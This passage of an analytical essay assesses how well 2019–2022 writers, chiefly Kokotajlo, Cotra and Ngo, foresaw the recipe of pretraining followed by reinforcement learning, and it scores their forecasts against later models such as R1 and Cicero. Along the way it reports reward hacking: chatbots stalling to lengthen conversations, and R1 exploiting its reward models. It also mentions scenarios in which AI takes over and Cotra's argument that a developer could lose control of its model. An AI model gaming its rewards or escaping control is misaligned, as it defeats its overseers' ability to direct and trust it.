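Jang proposed getting the results of RL without using it. For example, a network could learn to predict the actions of thousands of players, good and bad, with each player's final score included in the input. A user could then enter a high score and ask what such a player would do next. A method called Decision Transformer already worked this way. Jang thought descriptions in ordinary language would be even better than scores, because they can specify the task and style as well as the skill level. When a colleague pointed out that attempts to make language models do what people want had often relied on RL, Jang suggested the same approach, which was to label the model's outputs by how well they turned out, train on all of them, and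 then ask for good ones.

Jang deliberately chose a design that fails the second test. In December 2021, he repeated the argument in *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, where he suggested using language models to "bolt generalization" onto robots.

Jang's formula, which he called hand-wavy, also helps explain why RL became practical. Pretraining reduces H(a). Ranzato's team estimated that it cut the choice at each step from 10,000 words to about 50, or from 13.3 bits to 5.6. Jang compared RL with supervised learning as alternative ways to train a network, and didn't consider how much easier RL would be for a network already pretrained on the data.

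The pseudonymous blogger nost was less hopeful about prediction. *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) first set out the enthusiasts' argument in four steps. The loss will keep falling as models grow. It may fall to the limit set by the real randomness of text. A model at that limit would have a large share of human abilities, since it could continue a textbook on advanced mathematics or a debate between leading economists. Each affordable increase in size makes a model noticeably smarter.

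The blogger accepted the first three steps but rejected the last. GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt and did about as well as BERT-Large on most tests in a standard language benchmark. BERT-Large was 500 times smaller, but researchers had fine-tuned it for each test. The blogger predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and might one day be parts of a general AI.

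This forecast failed, but the reasoning behind it was very close to the case for large-scale RL. A language model is trained to continue a text as its author would, mistakes included, so prompting it can reveal much less than it is able to do. The blogger compared a proper test to putting food at the end of a maze, and suggested making the model part of an agent that earns reward. If the model has a useful ability, the agent will learn to draw it out. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME is what one would expect if that is true. But the blogger was proposing a way to measure a model's abilities, and did not suggest that developers should train the strongest models this way. He published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, and by then he no longer endorsed all of it.

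### Many narrow services

K. Eric Drexler questioned the assumption, shared by most of these writers, that general AI would be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would become general through a growing range of services that together could perform any task, including developing new services. He wrote that "broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused competencies". He described RL as a powerful way to train individual services. He also proposed training models to predict human approval, using text, video and the judgements of large numbers of people, an idea close to the reward model.

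Developers instead trained one network on everything, but the same disagreement now arises within the RL stage. Patel asked Amodei why companies were building environments to teach models particular products, such as the messaging program Slack, if the models could learn for themselves. That practice looks much like Drexler's focused competencies. Amodei replied that the aim was not to cover every skill. He said that GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of text, did badly on other kinds, and that models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad range. He expected the same of RL as training expanded from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and said that Anthropic already saw skills carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

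### What insiders found unsurprising

Published texts may be a poor guide to what well-informed people believed. Gwern complained in December 2020 that almost no researcher would go on record about what larger models could do. Some may have had no opinion, and others may have kept theirs private, since a laboratory that thinks it knows how to build general AI has little reason to tell its competitors.

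Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario of AI development in August 2021. In 2025 a reader asked him whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found it a slightly boring default. Kokotajlo replied that it had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and he remembered acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him that it seemed about right. The reader also asked whether he had predicted unusually well or had simply paid attention to the right things before other people did. Kokotajlo didn't see much difference, because in his experience the best way to make unusually good predictions is to notice what matters while few people are looking, then extrapolate in a fairly basic way.

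His memory of a few friendly comments is weak evidence. People who liked the scenario were more likely to write to him, and someone who says that a long scenario is "about right" does not necessarily agree with its predictions about RL. But his recollection fits what Sutskever published in 2020 and Gwern's remark that recent progress had been easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". The expectation was probably rare among AI researchers but fairly common among a small number of people at two companies. If so, an outsider such as Gwern deserves credit mainly for recognising which specialists to believe when most of the field disagreed with them.

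### Searching for hits finds hits

Everyone in this comparison is here because someone, knowing how things turned out, went looking for early descriptions of the recipe. Such a search is almost certain to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 people wrote about routes to general AI before 2022, and that each had a 2% chance of combining pretraining and RL in the right order by luck. The chance that at least one of them would do so is

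1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

and the expected number is four. Four texts that match the recipe would then tell us nothing about whether their authors understood anything that the other 196 did not.

A single long text can also contain passages that fit different outcomes. Readers could now quote Gwern's argument about the last fraction of a bit if prediction alone had been enough, or his description of simple RL algorithms on top of large networks if RL from random weights had won. He believed that scale would make many methods work, which was right and important but gave him little reason to choose between them. Jang and "Reward is enough" did choose, so events could show that they were wrong. A text that argues for the two-stage recipe against its rivals therefore deserves more credit than one that mentions it among several possibilities.

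Gwern wrote in 2020 that the human capacity for hindsight was "boundless", and he asked confident sceptics whether they had written down predictions of abilities like GPT-3's. As far as he knew, nobody had predicted where those abilities would appear. His own list of people who had foreseen the rise of deep learning includes Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Amodei. But he drew it up after the event, and, like any list of successful forecasters, it leaves out everyone who was equally confident about an approach that failed.

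## How accurate was Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario of 2021?

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a year-by-year scenario of AI development from 2022 to 2026. He wrote 2022 first, then wrote each later year as if everything in the earlier ones had happened. He knew of no equally detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible, but he admitted that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to reach that level of detail, and he expected the real world to depart from the story quickly.

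Only a few paragraphs of the post describe how models would be trained. They begin with companies turning text predictors into chatbots and end with RL turning pretrained models into working assistants. The rest of the post covers topics such as propaganda, the chip industry and what chatbots would say about their own feelings.

### Chatbots and notes-to-self

In the scenario's 2022, several companies have models about the size of GPT-3 that are trained on images and video as well as text, and typically fine-tuned to answer questions correctly or hold a conversation. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals consider them shallow. Kokotajlo was right about the year, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It wasn't a very risky prediction. OpenAI had been fine-tuning language models on human preferences since 2019, and the day after publishing the post,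 Kokotajlo added that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. Even so, he later doubted whether he should have made chatbots so prominent, until he saw how people received ChatGPT.

Critics found errors in Kokotajlo's predictions for 2022. He had written that GPT-3 would be obsolete that year, but one reader pointed out late in 2022 that a variant of GPT-3 was still the best model available to outside developers. The same reader noted that the giant models he had predicted, trained on images and video, had not appeared. When another reader made the same point about GPT-3, Kokotajlo replied that there was hardly any reason left to use the original version. But he conceded that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

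In the passage on 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that a single pass through a large model is like a snap judgement, based on a great deal of experience but no reasoning. Some developers in the story try to fix this by having the model write "notes-to-self", so that each pass can build on the last. This works much less well than they hoped, even with fine-tuning, because the model gets distracted and writes gibberish.

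Kokotajlo correctly identified what was missing. Reasoning models do use their own text in this way, and the public had no such model until OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. His scenario was too pessimistic only about the last months of that year.

Kokotajlo later described his passage on notes to self as a stronger prediction than it was. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview for the magazine Asterisk, he said that once developers had chatbots, the obvious next step was to train them to write a lot of text that moved them towards better answers, and that this was what he had meant by notes to self. But in the 2021 post he mentions the notes only as a disappointment and never writes that RL will make them work. He came closest in the passage on 2025, where researchers lose interest in making models bigger and prefer "making them run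 longer" before they answer. That is a good short description of o1, which was released a few months before 2025.

### A board game three years early

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then give their orders simultaneously, without having to keep their promises. Players need allies to gain ground, so the game requires both conversation and planning, and Kokotajlo chose it as the task on which researchers would first combine the two. In his scenario for 2025, researchers take a giant pretrained transformer, make it one component of a larger system of neural networks, and "fine-tune the whole system via RL". They also build a website that attracts a million players, because a system that practises only against other AIs may learn habits that fail against people.

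Meta announced Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy at a human level, on 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's release. Kokotajlo's scenario had placed this about three years later. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling its opponents that one player was an AI (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

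Meta (2022) described how Cicero works in four steps:

1. It predicts what every player will do, from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It refines the prediction by planning, and settles on a move for itself and a move for the player it is talking to.
3. It writes several possible messages that fit those moves.
4. It discards messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken its position.

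The messages came from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. It had learned from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 earlier games. A separate planner, trained with RL through self-play, chose the moves. The self-play included no conversation because simulating it would have taken a very large amount of computation.

Diplomacy is a game of alliances, so self-play can also cause a problem that it doesn't cause in Go, which is that copies of an AI settle on ways of cooperating that people don't share. When one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle produce a player that nobody can beat on average. An earlier algorithm was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but played badly with several people, even without conversation. Kokotajlo foresaw this problem, although Meta solved it with records of old games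 instead of a million new players. During planning and RL, Bakhtin and colleagues kept Cicero close to human play with a formula of the same form as the one for the best policy in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments. The probability that a person would make a move replaces the original model's probability, and the move's value replaces the reward model's score.

The result depends heavily on the constant that sets how strongly the planner is pulled towards human habits (β in the GPT-2 formula). Suppose people choose a safe move 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time, and the bold one is worth 0.1 more. With the constant at 0.1, the planner gives the bold move a probability of 40%. At 0.01, it gives the bold move more than 99.9%.

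Reward therefore never changed Cicero's language model, so Cicero fails the second test, which the system Kokotajlo imagined passes. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) likewise describes the language model as mainly translating the planner's predictions into dialogue. After Cicero's release, Kokotajlo noted that Diplomacy had come sooner than he expected but "in a less generalizeable way".

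The language model may not have mattered much to Cicero's result. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another and let only three of the seven copies in each game send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), and the margin of error included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Meta had reached human level at Diplomacy with a planner and a fairly small language model to write its messages, so the milestone Kokotajlo picked did not need the technology he was using it to mark.

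He told Collier that Cicero had been "kind of cheating" because, as he remembered it, Cicero played as well as people only if they didn't know it was an AI. Later evidence suggests otherwise. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games in which they asked participants to guess which players were AIs. The participants reliably identified Cicero, but it still won nearly every game, including games against top players.

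*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy without Cicero's special components or its training on human games. This is closer to the general ability that Kokotajlo had in mind for 2025, although playing the game is much easier than matching experts at it.

### Where the two lines met

In the story's 2026, developers use the technology from Diplomacy to combine the knowledge of pretrained transformers with the "agentyness" of game-playing AI. They train bigger models for longer on more games. The same technology finally makes AI assistants useful for "various serious economic tasks".

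Kokotajlo told Collier that the two lines of technology did merge, but that he had been wrong about how. He had imagined developers adding actual games to a language model's training, but they built RL environments from mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead. A year before the interview, when a reader asked what he would change in his predictions for 2025 and 2026, he named the emphasis on games as the main thing.

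When he explained this error to Collier, he said that playing a video game requires a model to process a huge number of images, which is expensive, and that a company would earn little more from a chatbot that could play Minecraft. He said he should have done some rough arithmetic.

The arithmetic for Diplomacy is also discouraging. R1-Zero's RL run comprised 5.3 million attempts. In Cicero's league a game could take up to two hours, and it needed six human opponents:

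5.3 million games × 2 hours × 6 people ≈ 64 million hours of human play

The website in the story could just about have supplied this if each of its million players had played for 64 hours. DeepSeek needed no opponents because a program could check the answers.

Kokotajlo understood the general principle. In his scenario's 2023, some believers argue that existing methods could produce a self-driving car if it could crash a hundred thousand times during RL, and he noted that nobody could afford that many crashes. This is a good reason to use RL on games, where failures do little damage, but it applies equally to mathematics and code, and Polu and Sutskever's theorem prover was already a year old when he wrote.

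He also expected a more complicated system. He called his arrangements of models "bureaucracies" because one model passes work to another, as officials in an office do. He told Collier that people now call the same idea an agent framework. Such frameworks exist, but R1-Zero learned to check its own work without one.

### The story on the seven tests

| Test | What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 | Result |
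|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction first | A giant pretrained transformer | Pass |
| 2. RL on the same network | RL adjusts the whole system, transformer included | Pass |
| 3. Broad tasks | Diplomacy and video games, then assistants for economic tasks | Pass, though most of the practice is on games |
| 4. Source of reward | Success in games, and users' reactions to chatbots | Pass, but largely the wrong rewards |
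| 5. Written working | Notes-to-self that disappoint, then models that run longer | Partly |
| 6. Large RL stage | RL supplies the agency that pretrained models lack | Pass |
| 7. Date or confidence | A year for every step, but no probabilities | Pass |

The second result depends on Kokotajlo's statement that RL would train the whole system, which includes the transformer. If he had written only that the transformer becomes "a component in a larger system", his design would have been as ambiguous as Gwern's remark about components that could be plugged into other systems.

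On the fourth test, Kokotajlo was right that companies would train chatbots on people's reactions. He also described reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to stall because its developers have rewarded long conversations. But he did not mention rewarding models for right answers or for passing software tests, which supplied the reward for most of R1's gains in mathematics. Gwern had at least listed coding among the tasks a year earlier, though only in a question.

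The 2021 post stops before these systems transform the world. In a comment written after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said that his median date for powerful AI had been around 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He worried that readers who expected another 20 years of ordinary progress had agreed with the story without noticing where it led. He wrote this later, so it doesn't count as part of the forecast, but it shows that he considered the recipe a path to general AI and not only to better assistants.

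### Grading a story

Admirers have sometimes overstated the scenario's accuracy. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the date of the Diplomacy milestone and a predicted rise in AI propaganda that never came. He also wrote that the scenario preceded ChatGPT by two years, but the gap was about 16 months. Alexander was promoting a new scenario, *AI 2027*, that he had helped Kokotajlo write.

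*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is a more careful attempt. A reader named Jonny extracted every prediction he could find for the first three years. He graded them mostly by intuition, in about an hour.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(Jonny's printed totals for the last two columns are each too low by one.) The share of correct predictions falls from 78% to 44% in two years, as one would expect if each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. Jonny thought the technical predictions were generally better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

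Another grader would have produced a different table. For 2024, Kokotajlo predicted that "we don't see anything substantially bigger" than the previous year's models. Jonny listed this among the post's most impressive predictions, but Collier listed it among the things that did not happen, since some companies did train bigger models that year. Kokotajlo agreed with her. He had given no threshold for "substantially", so neither grader is clearly wrong.

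The dates of predictions can be just as hard to pin down. Kokotajlo and his readers have argued on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which he founded, about what *AI 2027* predicted and for when. One reader thought it predicted that AI systems would learn continually by the end of 2025, but in the scenario this happens in early 2027.

A forecast with a probability avoids these arguments, provided that someone has defined the event well. A common measure is the Brier score:

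score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose that in 2021 two people estimated the probability that a leading company would apply large-scale RL to a pretrained language model by the end of 2025. The one who said 60% would now score 0.16, and the one who said 10% would score 0.81. Nobody can calculate such a score for Kokotajlo, because he never said how likely he thought any step was.

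Nor can we treat the story as one big claim. If it contained 35 independent predictions and each had a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would come true is

0.7^35 ≈ 0.000004

or about four in a million. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, made this objection to the later scenario, writing that events are vastly more likely to go some other way. The objection is correct, but Kokotajlo had said the same about his own story in 2021. He told Collier that a full story is bound to get a lot wrong, and that he sees stories as a complement to probabilities and not a substitute for them. Writing one forces the author to check that each step could really follow from the last, and it can raise questions that no one had thought to ask. In 2021 few people were asking when RL on language models would produce useful agents, so there was no such question for anyone to put a probability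 on.

It is fair to weigh each detail of the story by how much else in it depends on that detail. Nothing later in the story depends on the website with a million players, so Kokotajlo deserves no blame for inventing it and would have deserved little credit if someone had built it. He also committed himself to the merger of pretrained models with RL. He was right, and this matters more, because everything he wrote about 2026 would have been based on a mistake if pretraining alone or RL from scratch had produced good agents. By the same standard, games were a real error, because the story's 2026 assistants are a product of training on games.

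Kokotajlo deserves less credit for his dates than for the order of the steps. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. One reader of the original post suspected that the format affected the timing, because an author who writes one chapter per year will tend to put one big step in each. With one chapter for every two years, the same author might tell the same story at half the speed.

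The real sequence was also less orderly than the scenario. AI reached human-level Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The agents of 2025 arrived roughly on time, but by his own account they did not develop from the Diplomacy work. In the post, he had invited anyone who criticised him with hindsight to produce an equally detailed story from 2021. One reader replied at the time with a list that had taken half an hour to write. It predicted that research models would begin to use web browsers and terminals in 2022, and that in 2023 large pretrained models would displace earlier RL methods for making decisions in interactive environments, partly because they need fewer samples. The list was much less detailed than the scenario and too early on the second point, but it put pretrained models at the centre of decision-making without a board game as an intermediate step.

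## How closely did "human feedback on diverse tasks" match what was built?

Kokotajlo correctly predicted the order of training but expected models to get most of their practice in games. In July 2022, seven months after the cut-off, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy described training on a much wider range of tasks and called the method human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. Part of what she described was already public, because OpenAI had published InstructGPT four months earlier. How much credit she deserves therefore depends partly on what she had written before 2022. This also applies to Richard Ngo, who adopted almost the same assumption a month after her essay.

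### What Ngo and Cotra wrote before 2022

Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer who later joined OpenAI, published the report "AGI safety from first principles" in September 2020. In it he contrasted two ways of building AI. Developers can optimise a system for each job separately, as DeepMind did with Go, or they can have a system learn general skills on tasks with plenty of data and then apply them to tasks with little. Ngo thought that jobs like running a company would need the second approach, because there are far too few chief executives to learn from and RL often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks.

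Ngo took his examples of general skills from both halves of the two-stage recipe. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had picked up many language skills by predicting text, and an RL agent might learn to follow instructions in a simulated world and so acquire the planning ability it would need in the real one. But he didn't suggest training the same network first one way and then the other. When he discussed whether AI would pursue goals, he treated the two as separate routes with different results. A language model given more unsupervised and supervised training might answer questions that no human can answer and still have no goals of its own. His main example of training that would produce an agent was RL in an elaborate virtual world, though he thought long text-only conversations might also work. The conversation idea comes close to the recipe but leaves out pretraining, and Ngo added that it was very uncertain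 which kind of training would work best. He did correctly anticipate why companies would want RL, expecting economic pressure to favour whatever training made AI most agentic because such AI would be the most useful.

Ngo was a little more definite in a March 2022 interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He thought neural networks and RL were "here to stay" and called self-supervised learning "pretty fundamental". He was listing ingredients, as Amodei remembers doing in 2017. Ngo still didn't know whether developers would have to build in algorithms such as AlphaGo's tree search.

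Cotra's best-known early work, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), forecasts when transformative AI might arrive, using the human brain as a guide to how much computing such a system would need. The research group Epoch AI describes her method as treating computing as the key bottleneck, which turns a question about dates into one about a measurable quantity. Ngo told Filan that he largely deferred to this report on timing and recalled its median date as around 2045 or 2050. Her forecast could come true whatever order developers trained their models in, so it is not evidence that she foresaw the recipe. But she wrote that the report had emerged from discussions with her technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on the GPT-2 experiments with human feedback.

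In March 2021 Cotra published a proposal that does have both stages in the right order. She thought GPT-3's training data probably contained enough about illness for it to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But when given a question, GPT-3 continued the text as a random internet user might, instead of giving the best advice it could. She urged researchers to take existing models, preferably with well over a billion parameters, and train them to be as useful as possible at tasks like this. She wrote that human demonstrations alone would probably not be enough, and that RL from human feedback would probably be necessary. She used the summariser that Stiennon and colleagues had trained as the example to follow, and suggested extending the work to coding, translation, and questions about economics or physics.

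This proposal came a year before InstructGPT and passes the first four of the seven tests. But Cotra was proposing safety research. She wanted to learn how people could supervise a model that knew more than they did, and she did not predict that companies would build their strongest models this way. She also excluded tasks for which a program can calculate the reward, because they were too easy to teach researchers much about supervision. In Go, she wrote, winning and losing are a precise enough signal to draw out everything the network can do, given enough training. Three and a half years later, OpenAI and DeepSeek made their largest gains by using RL to train language models on the kind of tasks she had excluded.

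### How Magma trains Alex

Cotra returned to the subject in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022), this time considering a much more ambitious system. She argued that a company that built powerful AI in the most obvious way would probably lose control of it. She illustrated this with a fictional company, Magma, which trains a single network called Alex. Magma wants Alex to do everything a scientist or engineer can do at a computer. For simplicity, Alex receives an image of the screen and responds with a keystroke or mouse movement. Training has three steps.

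1. Alex learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video.
2. Alex learns to imitate what a person would do after seeing the same things on the screen. The examples could come from screen recordings and keystroke logs on the laptops of Magma's staff. After this step, Alex uses a computer roughly as a person would and no longer presses keys at random.
3. Alex attempts a wide variety of tasks, and RL makes its successful behaviour more likely.

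The third step is divided into episodes. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a game of chess, and consists of a long series of observations and actions, some of which earn a reward. Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cotra gave no value for γ, but it matters a lot for long tasks. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 1,000 further steps is worth only 0.00004 at the start, so training would give Alex almost no incentive to prepare for it. If γ is 1, the reward counts in full. R1-Zero is a simple case of the same scheme. Each attempt at a question is an episode, the reward comes at the end, and DeepSeek's algorithm gives every token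 in the attempt the same advantage, however early it came.

Cotra gave five examples of tasks and rewards, which can be set beside those in DeepSeek's account of R1.

| Task | Reward in Cotra's essay | Reward in R1's training |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | How close the answer is to correct, as judged by people, and how quickly it comes | A program checks the answer |
| Games | The score, the chance of winning, and whether experts find the play sensible | None reported |
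| Software | How efficiently the code runs, bugs found by a compiler, an interpreter or human reviewers, and style as judged by people | A program compiles the code and runs tests |
| Answering questions | Whether people think the answer is truthful and helpful | Reward models trained on preferences |
| Business advice | How promising the ideas sound, and how well things go when people act on them | None specific to business |

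### Alex and the models of 2025 and 2026

The first step matches what developers do, although R1 learned from text alone. The second step is less accurate. R1-Zero had no imitation stage, and most of the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 were solutions written by an earlier version of the model, not recordings of people. WebGPT, which first learned from people using its browser, came much closer in 2021.

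Cotra's picture of a model working at a screen described later agents well. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, received screenshots and returned mouse and keyboard actions, and OpenAI had trained the underlying model with RL. Cotra doubted that the most capable systems would work in quite this way, since formats designed for machines would be more efficient. Coding agents have largely proved her right, because they mostly exchange text with a command line and don't need screenshots. Her list of what Alex should be able to do also includes sending Slack messages, and by 2026 companies were building environments to train models in this skill.

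Her expectations about reward were less accurate. Cotra expected developers to combine human judgement with automatic signals, such as whether a program compiles, and she noted that people might sometimes defer to an automatic score entirely. But she expected human feedback to play "an essential role", and in her mathematics example people decide how close the answer is to correct. That would be very expensive for R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the total would be

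5.3 million × 10 minutes ≈ 880,000 hours

or about 440 years of full-time work. A reward model avoids most of this labour because it learns from a sample of human judgements. However, R1 learned to exploit its reward models if it trained against them for too long.

Cotra knew the facts that make mathematics well suited to RL. In the *Appendices* to her essay, she considered making Alex prove that its claims were true. She thought this would work well in mathematics and physics, where "arguments and demonstrations are unusually cheap and decisive", but not in economics or policy. But she was writing about how to keep a model honest, and did not conclude that RL would advance fastest where claims are easy to prove.

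Cotra also suggested giving Alex more reward for solving a problem quickly. R1-Zero received no such bonus, and its attempts grew longer as its scores rose. In Cotra's account of the training, Alex never writes out its working, so the account fails the fifth test. Elsewhere in the essay, she mentioned penalising a model for thinking too long, on the grounds that a model that takes more time may be more likely to be lying.

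### The most straightforward route

Cotra called this kind of training the baseline because every part of it already existed. Developers had trained GPT-3 by prediction and had used imitation to prepare AlphaStar for RL. They had used human feedback to make models follow instructions and search the web, and automatic rewards to train game-playing programs. She didn't list Polu and Sutskever's theorem prover, which had combined automatic rewards with a pretrained language model two years earlier. According to Cotra, Alex differed from existing models mainly in its scale, its better data, and its harder and more varied tasks. A team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and enough money for human labour could start at once, without learning to do anything fundamentally new.

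That last claim has held up well. R1 learned to reason through next-token prediction, supervised fine-tuning and an RL algorithm not very different from the one Google had used on its translator in 2016. The claim is also stronger than it may seem, because in July 2022 the published evidence did not suggest that more RL on a language model would add much ability. WebGPT's best version did not use RL, and InstructGPT's gains were mostly in how much people liked its answers. Cotra assumed that RL on hard tasks would build on what a model had learned by prediction and make it a creative planner. InstructGPT had not shown this, so she deserves credit for it on the sixth test.

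But she did not predict that transformative AI would come about this way. She called the story of Alex "not my mainline picture" and very unlikely to happen in exactly that form. She thought HFDT might not work at all, for example because the model would have to be too large to afford or because developers couldn't create enough hard and varied tasks. She thought the most likely future was one of slower progress, with different models specialising in different kinds of work. Companies would keep improving these models for years, and the models would learn mostly by doing real jobs.

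So far, developers have continued to train general models that handle mathematics, code and conversation, which is closer to the simplified story than to Cotra's mainline view. The mainline view was more accurate about the use of earlier models. In the simplified story, Magma trains Alex in a single run without using any earlier model, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 on hundreds of thousands of solutions from a predecessor. However, those solutions came from laboratory exercises rather than years of real work.

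Cotra wrote that transformative AI could plausibly arrive in the next 15 to 30 years, which means between 2037 and 2052. She also put the chance that it would arrive within ten years at more than 5%. This second figure is easy to misread as the odds of success for HFDT, but it covers transformative AI by any route. She linked it to the method by saying that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely it was that developers would have built it in roughly this way. In symbols,

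P(HFDT | transformative AI soon) > P(HFDT | transformative AI later)

where the bar means "given". She gave no number for either side, and nobody can score the comparison before transformative AI exists. It was still a useful thing to say in 2022. Someone who expected slow progress could reasonably expect new methods to replace the existing ones, while someone who expected fast progress had to expect developers to scale up what they already had. Progress since then has been fast, and developers have mostly scaled up what they had. That is what her reasoning implied, although she had thought slower progress more likely.

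Cotra also did not present the idea as her own discovery. She knew of "increasingly many executives and ML researchers at AI companies" who believed that something like HFDT could work soon, and she wrote that several major companies were already trying to scale it up. A few researchers she had spoken to thought the scenario much more likely than she did. These people were ahead of her in believing in the recipe, but they had published little about it. Kokotajlo recalls that his friends at OpenAI and Anthropic found his scenario about right, which suggests that they had similar expectations. Cotra's contribution was to write down what such people expected in enough detail for others to check it.

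### A shared assumption

In August 2022 Ngo published, as sole author, the first version of a paper on the same danger. He too assumed a single network, with one output trained to predict data and another trained by RL to carry out many different tasks on a computer. The rewards would come from both people and automatic checks. He cited Cotra's work. This version also came after the cut-off but before ChatGPT, and it passes the first four tests.

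Ngo then revised the text with two co-authors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) again assumes a single large network trained by self-supervised learning on a large body of data and by RL on a wide range of computer-based tasks. It lists InstructGPT, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, and Adept's ACT-1, which operated ordinary software, as systems that already used parts of this method. The revised text discusses ChatGPT, so only Ngo's solo version can count as a forecast, and even that describes an assumption more than a prediction. Ngo and colleagues wrote that they had chosen one specific possibility "for the sake of concreteness" and that most of their analysis would still apply if developers used other methods, including the one Jang favoured, in which a network learns to predict successful behaviour without RL.

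The paper changed again before it appeared at a conference in 2024. This version, by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, explicitly puts pretraining before RL. But in its main assumption, the reward now comes only from a model of human preferences, without the automatic checks that Ngo had included in August 2022. ChatGPT had by then made RLHF the best-known way to train a language model with reward, so the revision brought the paper closer to practice at the time. It also made the paper less accurate about the near future, because OpenAI released o1 the same year.

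### "Approximately 0"

Cotra's essay starts from the assumption that HFDT could produce AI able to do every part of scientific research. One reader, a machine-learning PhD student at Cambridge, put the probability of that at "approximately 0". HFDT might produce a good research assistant that drafted papers or ran laboratory robots under controlled conditions. But an autonomous researcher also has to come up with new ideas and judge which are good. The student thought RL was badly suited to teaching this, because people find such work hard to evaluate, rewards are rare, and a single attempt can take an extremely long time. RL from human feedback had worked in constrained settings with short episodes and frequent, accurate feedback.

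After talking to many academics and to some people at DeepMind and Google Brain, the student believed that most researchers agreed. A commenter who worked at OpenAI had never met a machine-learning researcher with that view, but admitted that people who held it were unlikely to work there. Both may have described their acquaintances accurately, but surveys suggest that the student's acquaintances were more typical, at least on timing. Ngo and colleagues cite two surveys in which the median researcher expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2061 and 2059, respectively.

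Other readers questioned the argument itself. One replied that in some fields, such as mathematics, checking a result is much easier than finding one, so human judgement need not be the obstacle. Another pointed out that the transformer was only five years old, and that a similar argument in 2017 would have ruled out much of what language models could do by 2022. The student answered that the same reasoning could be used against the need for any breakthrough. The original transformer paper had also shown that a bigger model did much better, whereas early work on RLHF had shown no obvious way to cope with rare rewards and long tasks.

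The reply about mathematics turned out to be the most important. R1-Zero learned from a single accuracy reward at the end of each long attempt, which is about as rare as a reward can be. What matters is whether any attempts succeed. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^16

R1-Zero began with an average score of 15.6% on AIME. At that success rate, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 independent attempts is 93%. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it is 1.6%. The student was right that rare rewards are a serious problem for RL, but pretraining had made successes common enough for RL to work.

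Long tasks have also proved less of an obstacle than the student expected. By late 2026, models often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. This refutes the claim that such training cannot produce new ideas, at least in fields where a computer can check the results. The student's near-zero estimate was about the whole of scientific research, which no AI yet carries out without people, so it hasn't strictly been proved wrong, but it would be very hard to defend today.

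The doubts about human feedback have held up better. Developers still have no dependable way to reward a model for choosing the right experiment when the result will take a year to arrive. They made most of their progress by turning to tasks that don't require such judgements, a change that *Foom & Doom 2* calls a pivot to RL on verifiable rewards. The same essay describes a brain-like form of general AI, not yet invented, that would have more in common with MuZero than with language models. So the idea that general AI may need a different kind of algorithm still has support, even though existing methods have gone further than the 2022 version of the argument allowed for.

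## Which parts of the recipe did the forecasts miss?

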